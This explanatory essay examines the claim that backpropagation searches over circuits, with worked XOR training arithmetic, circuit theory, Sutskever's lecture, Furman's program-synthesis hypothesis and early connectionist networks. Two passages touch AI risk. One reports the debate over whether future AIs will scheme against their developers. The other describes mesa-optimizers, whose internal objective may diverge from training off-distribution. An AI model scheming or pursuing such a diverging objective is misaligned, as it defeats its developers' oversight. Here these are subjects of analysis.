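# Backpropagation as a search over circuits: the claim, the evidence, and how circuits are found in trained networks

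## What is a circuit, and what does backpropagation do to a network's weights?

An artificial neural network consists of many copies of one simple unit, the neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable factor (a weight), adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training a network means changing its weights until it produces the outputs its designers want. Almost all training today depends on backpropagation, which computes how a small change in each weight would change the network's error.

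A network is a circuit in the sense used in theoretical computer science, a graph of simple operations that turns inputs into an output. Training can then be seen as a search for weights that make the circuit do a task, which is roughly how Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes it. Judging that description requires some background on circuits and on what a single training step does to the weights.

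### Boolean, threshold and arithmetic circuits

Boolean circuits carry bits. Wires run from the inputs through gates to one or more outputs and never loop back. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates. Its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence even if everything else runs in parallel.

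Exclusive or (XOR), for example, is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The circuit (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2) computes it as "one or the other but not both", with size 4 and depth 3.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs. For a problem whose inputs can have any length, complexity theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length n, and ask how fast circuit size grows with n. They usually consider polynomial growth (such as n²) feasible and exponential growth (such as 2ⁿ) infeasible.

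In a threshold circuit, each gate compares a weighted sum of its input bits with a fixed number, the threshold, and outputs 1 (it "fires") if the sum is larger. AND is the gate x1 + x2 > 1.5, OR is x1 + x2 > 0.5, and NOT is −x > −0.5. So a threshold circuit can copy any Boolean circuit gate for gate, and sometimes it can compute the same function with far fewer gates.

Arithmetic circuits operate on numbers. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) uses a definition in which every vertex with no incoming wire holds an input or a constant, and every other vertex computes the sum or product of the values it receives. Such a circuit can compute only polynomials. *Arithmetic Circuits and Neural Networks for Regular Matroids* (2025) uses a broader definition that also allows subtraction, division, maximum and minimum.

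### XOR from three threshold gates

One threshold gate cannot compute XOR. Suppose it could, with weights w1 and w2 and threshold t. The gate must output 0 on (0, 0), so t is at least 0. It must output 1 on (1, 0) and on (0, 1), so w1 and w2 each exceed t. But then w1 + w2 exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the gate outputs 1 on (1, 1), where XOR is 0.

Three gates are enough. The first, h1, fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5. The second, h2, fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5. The output gate fires if h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5.

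| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Here h1 is an OR gate and h2 is an AND gate, so the circuit computes its output the same way as the Boolean version. It has size 3 and depth 2.

The trick extends to parity, the function that is 1 when the number of ones among n input bits is odd. The network has n hidden gates, and gate k fires (hk = 1) if the sum of the inputs exceeds k − 0.5. The output gate fires if h1 − h2 + h3 − … exceeds 0.5. When s of the inputs are 1, exactly the first s hidden gates fire, so the alternating sum is 1 for odd s and 0 for even s. For 64 bits, this takes 65 gates at depth 2, compared with 252 gates at depth 18 for a tree of the four-gate Boolean XORs.

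### A network is a circuit with adjustable constants

*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) describes a neural network as a directed acyclic graph with a neuron at each vertex and a weight on each edge. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, may add a constant called its bias, and passes the result through an *activation function*. In a feedforward network, the neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. A threshold gate is a neuron whose activation function is a step from 0 to 1, and its bias is the negative of the threshold.

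The XOR network can be written as an arithmetic circuit with fifteen gates, because each of its three neurons needs two multiplications, two additions and one activation. The circuit takes two inputs and nine constants (six weights and three biases). Training changes only the constants, not the graph. The graph and activation function, which together are the network's *architecture*, therefore determine a set of functions, one for each setting of the constants, and training selects one of them.

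Most activation functions don't fit the strict definition because they are not polynomials. A common example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max{0, z}. There are two easy ways to fix this. Barlag, Strieker and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks and Arithmetic Circuits*, add the activation function to the circuit as an extra gate type. With this addition, they prove an exact correspondence for graph neural networks, which take graphs as input. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* replaces the activation functions with polynomial approximations.

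### One step of training, with numbers

The XOR network above is a circuit whose weights a person chose. Training has to find weights from examples, and it fails with threshold gates because, as Livni and colleagues point out, the step function has zero derivative almost everywhere. A small change to a weight usually flips no gate, so the error stays the same and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weight.

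The standard remedy is to replace the step with a smooth function such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. This barely reduces what the network can represent. For example, multiplying every weight and bias in the hand-designed XOR network by 20 brings the sigmoid version within 0.0001 of the right answer on all four inputs.

Training starts from different weights, usually small random values. If h1 and h2 started with all their weights identical, they would always change in the same way, and the network would in effect have one hidden neuron. Suppose the starting weights are those in the table below, and the first training example is (1, 1), for which the output y should be 0.

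**Forward pass.** Write z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the sums that enter h1, h2 and the output.

- z₁ = 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6, so h1 = σ(0.6) = 0.6457.
- z₂ = −0.4 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3, so h2 = σ(0.3) = 0.5744.
- z₃ = 0.7 × 0.6457 − 0.5 × 0.5744 + 0.1 = 0.2647, so y = σ(0.2647) = 0.5658.

Take half the squared difference from the target as the error: E = ½(0.5658 − 0)² = 0.1601.

The backward pass uses the chain rule to calculate a distant quantity's effect on E as a product of local effects. If E depends on y and y depends on z₃, then ∂E/∂z₃ = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂z₃. The derivative of a sigmoid is its output times one minus its output, so every factor can be computed from values found in the forward pass.

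- At the output, ∂E/∂z₃ = 0.5658 × (0.5658 × 0.4342) = 0.1390.
- The weight from h1 to the output multiplies h1, so its derivative is 0.1390 × 0.6457 = 0.0897. For the weight from h2 it is 0.1390 × 0.5744 = 0.0798.
- Going back through the weight 0.7 into h1, ∂E/∂z₁ = 0.1390 × 0.7 × (0.6457 × 0.3543) = 0.0223.
- Going back through the weight −0.5 into h2, ∂E/∂z₂ = 0.1390 × (−0.5) × (0.5744 × 0.4256) = −0.0170.

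Both inputs are 1, so the two weights and the bias that feed h1 each have derivative 0.0223, and those that feed h2 each have derivative −0.0170. The nine derivatives together are the *gradient*.

**Update.** Subtract from each constant its derivative times a step size, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1:

| Constant | Start | Derivative | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 0.5 | 0.0223 | 0.4777 |
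| x2 to h1 | 0.3 | 0.0223 | 0.2777 |
| bias of h1 | −0.2 | 0.0223 | −0.2223 |
| x1 to h2 | −0.4 | −0.0170 | −0.3830 |
| x2 to h2 | 0.6 | −0.0170 | 0.6170 |
| bias of h2 | 0.1 | −0.0170 | 0.1170 |
| h1 to output | 0.7 | 0.0897 | 0.6103 |
| h2 to output | −0.5 | 0.0798 | −0.5798 |
| bias of output | 0.1 | 0.1390 | −0.0390 |

A second forward pass on (1, 1) gives 0.5013, and the error has dropped from 0.1601 to 0.1257. But on (1, 0), the same step lowered the output from 0.572 to 0.513, further from the correct value of 1. Training therefore combines gradients from many examples, either by averaging over a batch or by taking many small steps on different examples in turn. Each step uses only the local slope of the error, without any plan for XOR, an OR gate or an AND gate.

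### Backpropagation computes the gradient, gradient descent uses it

The backward pass and the update are separate procedures, but people often call both "backpropagation". *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which made the method famous, used "back-propagation" for the whole procedure of repeatedly adjusting the weights. Later usage is narrower. The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) uses the word only for computing the gradient, which another algorithm then uses to train the network. That algorithm is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. When it works from one example or a small random batch at a time, it is called stochastic gradient descent. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Tricks* (Bottou, 2012) classes the older "stochastic back-propagation" as an instance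 of stochastic gradient descent.

Backpropagation computes the direction in which to change the weights, and gradient descent changes them, so strictly speaking backpropagation doesn't search for anything itself. It matters because it saves computation. The obvious way to get the nine derivatives is to nudge each constant separately and rerun the network, which takes ten forward passes. With a billion weights, it takes about a billion. Backpropagation gets every derivative from one forward and one backward pass, because it computes shared quantities such as the 0.1390 above once and reuses them for the derivatives further back in the network.

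By the Baur–Strassen theorem in circuit theory, any arithmetic circuit that computes a quantity can be turned into one, larger only by a constant factor, that also computes all of the quantity's partial derivatives. Gunn (2026) applies this to training in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*. If an arithmetic circuit computes the error on each example, then arithmetic circuits can also compute the gradient and each weight update. Stacking the updates makes the entire training run one arithmetic circuit whose outputs are the trained weights. Gunn uses this to predict how a model would behave if its training had left out some of the data.

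### Representable and learnable

A function is *representable* by a network if some setting of the weights computes it. It is *learnable* if training reaches such a setting from a random start, with a feasible amount of data and time. The table of threshold gates shows that XOR is representable with three neurons, but the single update above does not show whether a long run of updates would reach weights that compute it.

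Livni and colleagues show that threshold networks can represent any function a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) can compute in T steps, using depth proportional to T and size proportional to T². A program that runs for T steps can be unrolled into a Boolean circuit of comparable size, and a fixed number of neurons can then replace each gate. A polynomial-size family of Boolean circuits therefore becomes a polynomial-size family of networks.

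Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, replace each gate in a circuit with ReLU neurons and list the resources each gate needs. AND takes one layer (for two bits, the single neuron max{0, x1 + x2 − 1} is enough) and XOR takes two. The resulting network has roughly as many neurons as the circuit has gates, and roughly the same shape. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, call the equivalence of feedforward networks and Boolean circuits "folklore". They translate programs written in a small language with loops and conditionals into networks, including a program that tests whether a number is prime.

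A network can also be translated into a Boolean circuit if its numbers have finite precision, as they do on any real computer. *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto, 2023) proves that the sizes of floating-point networks and of equivalent sets of Boolean rules are polynomially related. The match is looser for networks with idealised real numbers. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017) notes that theorists have proven gaps in power between real-valued networks of different depths, while the analogous questions about Boolean circuits remain open. It adds that neither kind of result implies the other.

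The polynomial size bound in these theorems is important because it means that any function with a reasonably small circuit also has a reasonably small network. With no limit on size, representability is trivial, because a network can act as a lookup table with one hidden neuron for each input pattern that should produce a 1. Such a table can need a number of neurons exponential in the number of input bits.

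But all of these proofs start from a known circuit and convert it into weights, so none of them gives a way to find the weights from examples. Kratsios and colleagues say explicitly that they study what networks can do given perfect data and idealised training. The main obstacle to finding the weights is computing time rather than a shortage of data, at least in the setting Livni and colleagues consider, where the number of examples required grows only polynomially with T. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) notes that deep networks can express any function that runs efficiently on a computer, but that learning them is computationally hard in general, even though they often train well in practice.

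### Two meanings of "circuit"

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, use "circuit" differently. They mean a *part* of the network's graph that they claim is responsible for a particular behaviour. Suppose training produced an XOR network with fifty hidden neurons, only two of which affected the output. A complexity theorist would call the entire network the circuit, whereas an interpretability researcher would use the word for just those two neurons and their connections to the inputs and the output.

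Each of these two meanings goes with a different activity. Training is said to perform *circuit search*, which means finding weights that make the network compute the wanted function. Researchers do *circuit discovery* after training, when they look for the parts of the network responsible for a behaviour without changing the weights. The two are easy to confuse because both can use backpropagation. Circuit search uses the gradient to decide how to change the weights, while circuit discovery can use it to estimate which parts of the network the behaviour depends on.

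Much recent work on circuit discovery concerns the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back, so later layers can still use early results. A layer usually has two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions. Each head compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and adds in a mixture of information from those positions in those proportions. *MLP layers* (from "multilayer perceptron") are small feedforward networks of the kind described above, applied to each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at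 the final position into a score for every possible next token. The whole computation is still a circuit of additions, multiplications and a few fixed functions, though an attention head also multiplies computed values by one another, while an ordinary neuron only multiplies them by weights. When researchers draw a circuit inside a transformer, the nodes are often whole attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges are the routes between them through the residual stream.

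## What does it mean to say that backpropagation searches over circuits?

In *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a guest lecture at MIT on 1 February 2018, Sutskever used the idea of a search over circuits to explain why deep learning works. He said that finding the shortest program that does very well on your data would give you the best possible generalisation, meaning the best predictions on cases outside the data. Nobody knows a feasible way to find that program, so the search is over small circuits instead. The data act as constraints on a network, and training with backpropagation makes repeated small changes to the network's weights until its predictions satisfy the constraints. Sutskever called this "the miraculous fact on which the rest of AI stands", but immediately added that the search succeeds only sometimes.

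(Sutskever used "backpropagation" in the older, loose sense, for the whole training procedure.)

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost certainly none can print the results of a million coin flips, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Of all n-bit strings, fewer than one in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter than the string itself.

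It isn't obvious why a short program should predict well, but a standard counting argument gives a precise version. Suppose a program gives wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of all cases. The chance that it still gets m random examples right is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so the chance that *any* such bad program fits all the examples is below 2^(k+1) × e^(−εm). Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives

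ε = ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, a 1,000-bit program that fits every example has an error rate below 0.7%. For a 100,000-bit program the bound is 69%, which is useless. A short program that fits many examples is unlikely to have done so by luck, while a long one can store the answers.

This is a little weaker than what Sutskever said, because the shortest program has the best guarantee but a slightly longer one might still predict better.

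Ray Solomonoff had proposed a more cautious ideal in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction averages the predictions of every program that agrees with the data so far, instead of choosing one, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose some computable predictor has a description of K bits. The average then gives every sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that this predictor gives it. Its total loss is therefore at most K bits greater than the predictor's, however long the sequence runs. For example, if a 500-bit rule predicts the weather well, Solomonoff induction's total loss is at most 500 bits greater than the rule's.

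Neither ideal is usable, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify them, so you can't rule out all the shorter candidates. A time limit makes the search finite but still leaves about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. The search also has little to guide it because, as Sutskever pointed out, a small edit inside a loop can change everything a program does. In a neural network, a small change to a weight usually changes the output only a little, which makes the gradient informative.

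### From small circuits to large ones with little information

Circuits are a worthwhile substitute only if they can do interesting computation. Sutskever described a 50-layer network as a parallel computer that gets 50 time steps. As an example, he said that a modestly sized network with two hidden layers can sort n numbers of n bits each, although computer scientists usually teach that parallel sorting takes about log n steps. The network can use fewer steps because a threshold neuron does more work in one step than an ordinary comparison. He said that a network can "learn" to do this, but this explains only what the network can represent and doesn't show that training finds the weights.

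He was also inconsistent about what training finds. He first said that backpropagation finds the best small circuit. In the questions afterwards, he said that it is easy to construct data for which finding the best weights of a very small network is NP-complete. (Nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-complete problems, and most theorists think none exists.) In practice, he said, people try gradient descent anyway "and somehow it works". So the defensible claim is that training often finds a circuit that fits the data well, though not necessarily the best one.

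Sutskever later dropped the word "small" too. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode recorded before the Covid-19 pandemic, he said that when he gave the lecture he hadn't fully absorbed the results on overparameterised networks, which have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. He would now describe the result of training as a large circuit "whose weights contain a small amount of information". In his view, training slowly moves information from the data into the weights, and somehow not very much ends up there.

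The amendment matters for the counting argument above. Writing out a network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits. With 50,000 examples, the bound on its error rate is then about 222, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. To guarantee less than 10% error, the network would need a description of about 7,200 bits. The theorem can therefore support the circuit search claim only if trained networks have descriptions far shorter than their lists of weights.

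Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had made the information in the weights part of the training objective in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They added random noise to each weight and let training adjust both the weight's average value and the amount of noise. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise doesn't need to be specified precisely, so it costs few bits. If the expected distribution of weights has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean μ and noise σ costs

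ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − ½

in natural units, which you divide by ln 2 to get bits. A weight of 0.5 with noise of only 0.01 costs 6.1 bits. A weight with mean 0 and noise 1 costs nothing, however many such weights the network has. Training minimised the sum of this cost and the cost of the network's errors, so a large network could count as simple.

Jürgen Schmidhuber took the shortest-program ideal more literally in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997). He searched over programs that write out a network's weights, favouring short and fast ones, and tested each resulting network on the training data. A network with a thousand identical weights is simple by this standard, because a short loop prints them all. The method generalised very well from few examples on toy problems, but it used no gradient and needed too much computation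 for larger problems.

Both papers looked for simplicity on purpose. Sutskever's claim is more surprising, because he thinks that ordinary training gets it without being told to.

### Four claims that can come apart

"Backpropagation searches over circuits" bundles together several claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
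|---|---|---|
| Representability | Some setting of the weights gives a good circuit for the task | A proof that every adequate circuit is too large or too deep for the network |
| Findability | Gradient descent reaches such a setting from a random start, with feasible data and time | A task that hand-set weights solve but on which training keeps failing |
| Preference for small circuits | Among circuits that fit the data, training favours the simpler ones | Training that regularly settles on complicated circuits when simpler ones fit equally well |
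| Readability | The circuit has parts with identifiable jobs | Proposed parts that fail to predict what happens when researchers alter them |

Some of these claims can be true without the others. A network might represent a lookup table, and training might find it, but the table isn't small. Its parts are easy to read because each stores one answer, but a table of stored answers doesn't generalise. Conversely, a network could generalise well through thousands of tiny interactions that nobody can divide into parts.

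Representability is the best established of the four, because the constructions in the previous section turn any reasonably small circuit into a reasonably small network. Still, a small network can't represent every function. There are 2^(1,048,576) different yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, but a network with 10,000 16-bit weights has only 2^(160,000) settings, so it can represent almost none of them. If networks of practical size do well on images and text, the functions behind those tasks must be very unusual.

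Findability requires the most care in defining failure. One failed run is weak evidence that gradient descent can't find a circuit, because another random start or step size might work. Parity is a better test because a hand-designed network can easily compute it, and theorists can ask whether *any* run of gradient descent would find that network.

Testing the preference claim requires fixing a measure of size before looking at the results. In the previous section, one circuit computed 64-bit parity with 65 threshold gates and another used 252 Boolean gates, while a program of a line or two computes parity for inputs of every length. Someone who chooses between gates, bits and program length after training can find a measure by which almost any network is simple.

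The claim that trained networks have readable parts comes mostly from interpretability research. Sutskever didn't argue for it in the lecture, and his case doesn't depend on it. It's also the hardest of the four claims to refute, since a failure to find readable parts may only mean that the researcher used the wrong tools. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running old video games. They learned little about how the chip worked, although engineers had designed every part of it. This is a good reason not to conclude too much from messy results. But if every unreadable network is blamed on the tools, no observation could count against the claim.

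### Training as program synthesis

In 2026 the researcher Zach Furman put forward a version that combines all four claims. He hypothesizes that deep learning succeeds because it performs a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for simple algorithms, built from parts, that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a composition of simple pieces that each act on only a few inputs. This restriction matters because a piece that could act on the whole input might just be a lookup table.

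Furman compares a network's architecture to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of generic logic components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The weights are the configuration, and the hypothesis is about the circuit that training configures. This is more specific than saying that a network is a program because a computer can execute it, which is trivially true of every network.

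Furman's direct evidence comes from networks that researchers have partly reverse-engineered. In one image classifier, neurons that detect wheels, windows and car bodies feed a neuron that detects cars. A small transformer trained on modular addition learned a method based on trigonometry. Furman accepts that such cases show only that training *can* find algorithms, and that clean examples are rare. He therefore also uses indirect evidence, such as the fact that the same architecture can memorise random labels yet generalise when the labels are real. That fits a search that prefers simple programs, since no simple program produces random labels, but it also fits other explanations of generalisation.

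One of two open problems Furman identifies is how to define a program in a continuous space of weights. The input-output function isn't enough, because a lookup table and a trigonometric algorithm can give identical answers on every pair of numbers. Dividing the weight space into regions, one per program, doesn't work well either. Suppose an XOR network has an extra hidden neuron connected to its output with weight v. The neuron does nothing at v = 0 and contributes to the answer at v = 1, but the output changes smoothly in between, so there is no natural point at which the old program stops and a new one starts. Furman hopes that points such as v = 0, where some of the weights have no effect, could supply the boundaries. He looks to singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of such points, to make this precise.

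The other problem is explaining why small local steps should reach a good program at all. Squared error is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the network's *outputs*, so it would keep falling if training could move the outputs straight towards the targets. But training changes the weights, so Furman concludes that the explanation must lie mainly in how weights map to functions. He guesses that simple programs lie along the paths to more complex programs that reuse their parts, which would let training build one part at a time.

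For some functions, a partly built circuit doesn't reduce error, though it's reasonable to guess that it would. If the function is the parity of ten random bits, for example, knowing the parity of the first nine doesn't help predict the answer, so a circuit that computes only those nine has no advantage over guessing.

A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab doubted that the hypothesis had much content. Programs are functions, the commenter argued, so learning them is a kind of curve fitting, as researchers who evolve programs have long said. The commenter also objected to the name, because "program synthesis" already refers to a field with practical techniques for generating programs from specifications or examples, including brute-force enumeration. "Program induction" would be closer to what Furman meant.

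Furman replied that he was making the converse claim, that fitting a generic function by gradient descent behaves like a search for simple programs. He considers this less trivial than saying that program search is a kind of function fitting, and he doesn't think it's true of polynomial regression. He kept the word "synthesis" because he expects training to construct a program step by step instead of enumerating candidates. The commenter then wondered who disagreed, since networks would hardly find the largest programs first. He or she expected the learned programs to resemble evolved ones, fairly modular but with a lot of odd coupling, and fairly simple but not the simplest possible.

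Furman's answer rebuts the charge of triviality, but it depends almost entirely on the bias toward simple, composed solutions. Without that bias, "program synthesis" would only be another name for fitting a flexible function.

### One circuit of fixed size

Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, has a more basic objection: training doesn't search over circuits of different sizes at all. The objection came up in a dispute about AI risk. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticised the argument that future AIs will probably scheme against their developers because schemers can have so many different goals. Part of their case was that counting functions in the same way would wrongly predict that networks always overfit.

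Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that the analogy counted the wrong thing and should have counted implementations. He used Solomonoff induction to argue that a simple function such as a straight line has a huge number of implementations, because you can pad a short program for the line with comments that do nothing.

Belrose replied that this formalism is irrelevant to neural networks because gradient descent adjusts the parameters of one arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time never change. It doesn't search over Turing machines or circuits of varying lengths, so arguments that weight programs by length or circuits by size don't apply. Hubinger said that restricting the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size was trivial, and that his criticism didn't depend on Solomonoff induction. Belrose asked for an example.

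*From SLT to AIT* considers programs of a single fixed length and gives them all equal weight. Suppose the length is 1,000 bits. If a function needs only 100 of them, the other 900 can take any value, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs compute it. A function that needs 110 bits has 2⁸⁹⁰ programs. The simpler function is therefore 1,024 times as likely in a random draw, exactly as if each extra bit had halved a function's weight. This bias towards simplicity comes from counting the programs and is not assumed in the set-up.

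Something similar can happen in a network. If a ReLU neuron's bias is negative enough that the neuron outputs 0 on every input, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's function. If two neurons compute the same thing, outgoing weight can be shifted from one to the other, again without changing the function. Unused and redundant parts like these let the *effective* circuit vary in size while the graph stays fixed, and smaller effective circuits take up more of the space of weights.

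I think this answers the part of Belrose's objection about size, but the part about running time is stronger. A short program can loop a billion times, while one pass through a 50-layer network has only 50 layers of sequential steps. A function with a tiny program may therefore have no circuit that fits in the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning can take more steps by running its circuit many times, but each pass has the same limit. The right ideal for a network is something like the simplest circuit within a given depth and width, and the shortest program can be a poor guide to that circuit.

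The padding argument also has a gap, because it gives the odds for drawing weights at random and keeping the first set that fits the data. Gradient descent instead starts at one point and moves downhill, so it may never come near the largest region of good weights. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over real network parameters, but that nobody understands that space well enough to do it effectively.

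The two sides disagree less than they seem to in the exchange, because Belrose accepts some bias towards simplicity and rejects one account of it. She wrote elsewhere that she doesn't mean Solomonoff's weighting when she talks about simplicity, and that she was studying the sense in which networks are biased towards "simple" functions.

The defensible claim, more modest than the one in the lecture, is that training searches over the settings of one large circuit, and that those settings include many smaller effective circuits. Sutskever's own remarks rule out a guarantee that training finds the best of them. The theorem about short programs explains why finding a simple one would be valuable, but it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to do so. Any such reason has to come from evidence about training.

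### Searching over circuits versus circuits that search

"Search" can also describe what a trained network does when it runs. A chess program searches when it lists possible moves, predicts the replies and picks the move with the best outcome. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a trained network that searches like this a *mesa-optimizer*, and the training procedure that produced it the *base optimizer*.

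Finding a circuit by search doesn't mean that the circuit itself searches. An engineer could try thousands of thermostat designs before choosing one, and the chosen thermostat would still only compare a temperature with a set point. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sutskever gave the network inside AlphaZero as an example of reasoning. AlphaZero normally combines this network with a separate search through future moves, but he said that the network plays Go better than 99.9% of people with that search switched off. This shows that a learned circuit can do well without an external search, but not whether the network looks ahead internally.

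Training can also produce circuits that learn. The Sutskever lecture described meta-learning, in which each training example is an entire task. The network receives some solved cases and a new case that it has to answer. Gradient descent takes many training steps to find the weights. To do well on tasks it hasn't seen, the resulting circuit must then use the solved cases to work out the task and answer in a single pass, with those weights fixed.

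Hubinger and colleagues think the distinction matters because the two searches can have different objectives. Gradient descent selects weights that lower the training error. A network that itself runs a search ranks options by some internal criterion, which could agree with the training objective on every training example but differ from it on other inputs.

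## How did early connectionists design networks by hand, train them, and read what training had found?

Connectionists model thinking with networks of simple units, and their earliest networks involved no training. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) treated nerve cells as logic gates and showed how to wire them together for a chosen task. In its model, the wiring is fixed, and a neuron fires one time step after enough of its excitatory inputs have fired, unless an inhibitory input has also fired. A single neuron can compute "A or B", "A and B" or "A and not B", or pass a signal on after a delay.

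With these pieces they could build a net for any logical statement about a fixed stretch of the recent past, as long as it didn't require a neuron to fire when no input had fired. Their example was an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment and cold if it stays there. They wrote two rules for it.

- The heat neuron fires at time t if the heat receptor fired at t − 1, or if the cold receptor fired at t − 3 but not at t − 2.
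- The cold neuron fires at time t if the cold receptor fired at both t − 2 and t − 1.

Two helper neurons are enough. Helper *a* repeats the cold receptor's signal one step later. Helper *b* fires if, one step earlier, *a* fired and the cold receptor didn't. The heat neuron then computes "heat receptor or *b*", and the cold neuron computes "*a* and cold receptor". After a brief cold touch at time 0, *a* fires at time 1, *b* at time 2 and the heat neuron at time 3. The heat neuron also fires three steps after the last signal of a long cold stimulus, which doesn't happen in the illusion. We can see this by reading the circuit, because every neuron has a known job.

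McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that indefinitely many nets satisfy the same statement. They also knew that learning changes real nervous systems. They argued that a fixed net could always imitate a changing one, but added that they didn't mean this equivalence as a factual explanation of learning.

### What a single trained layer cannot compute

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, learned only in its last layer. Fixed feature detectors received the input, and training adjusted the weights from these detectors to a threshold gate. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked what such a machine could compute if each detector received only some of the inputs.

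Their best-known result is that computing parity requires at least one detector that sees the whole input. Suppose each detector sees at most k of n input bits, and some choice of weights makes the output gate compute parity. Shuffling the input bits doesn't change their parity, so you can average the gate's weighted sum over all shuffles and it will still be above the threshold for exactly the odd inputs. The averaged sum depends only on s, the number of ones, and it is a polynomial in s of degree at most k. But it has to switch sides of the threshold each time s increases by one, from 0 up to n. A polynomial that crosses a level n times has degree at least n, so k must equal n.

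This doesn't contradict the small parity network described earlier, where every hidden gate reads all n bits. The theorem is about what fixed, local detectors leave for the last layer to do. (Parity is also hard for gradient descent to learn, but for other reasons.)

The obvious remedy was to train the detectors too, but nobody had a good rule for doing that. LibreTexts' *Empiricism and Internal Representations* explains that an output unit's error is easy to define because the unit has a target, but the task doesn't specify what a hidden unit should do. Backpropagation instead uses the derivative of the output error with respect to the hidden unit's activity, so the hidden unit doesn't need a target.

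### The symmetry detector

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* argued for backpropagation using two small tasks. In one, a network with six input bits had to output 1 if the last three bits were the mirror image of the first three. A single threshold gate can't do this. Its weighted sums would have to be above the threshold for the symmetric inputs 000000 and 100001, and at or below it for the asymmetric inputs 100000 and 000001. That is impossible because the two sums for the symmetric inputs have the same total as the two for the asymmetric inputs, whatever the weights are.

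The trained network had two hidden units. The weights from the six inputs to one of them were, in order,

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2.

Inputs at mirror-image positions have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so they cancel when both are 1. This explains why every symmetric input gives a sum of 0. To see why *only* symmetric inputs do, look at what the first three bits send to the hidden unit:

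| First three bits | Sum |
|---|---|
| 010 | −3.6 |
| 000 | 0 |
| 011 | 3.6 |
| 001 | 7.2 |
| 110 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 14.2 |
| 111 | 17.8 |
| 101 | 21.4 |

The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1:2:4, like the place values of a binary number, so the eight possible patterns of the first three bits have eight different sums. The last three bits contribute the negative of the sum for their mirror image, so the total is zero only when the two halves mirror each other. For 101101, the total is 21.4 − 21.4 = 0. For 101100, the last three bits are the mirror image of 001, so the total is 21.4 − 7.2 = 14.2.

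A sigmoid unit responds to large positive sums but not to large negative ones, so one hidden unit would miss about half of the asymmetric inputs. The second hidden unit has nearly the same weights with all the signs reversed, so it responds to the rest. Both units have a negative bias, which keeps them mostly off when their inputs cancel. The output unit has a bias of 6.4 and a weight of −8.8 from each hidden unit. If one hidden unit is fully on, the output's sum is −2.4 and its activity is about 0.08. If both are mostly off, the positive bias keeps the output on. With these weights, any hidden bias between about −2.4 and −0.6 would put every output on the correct side of 0.5.

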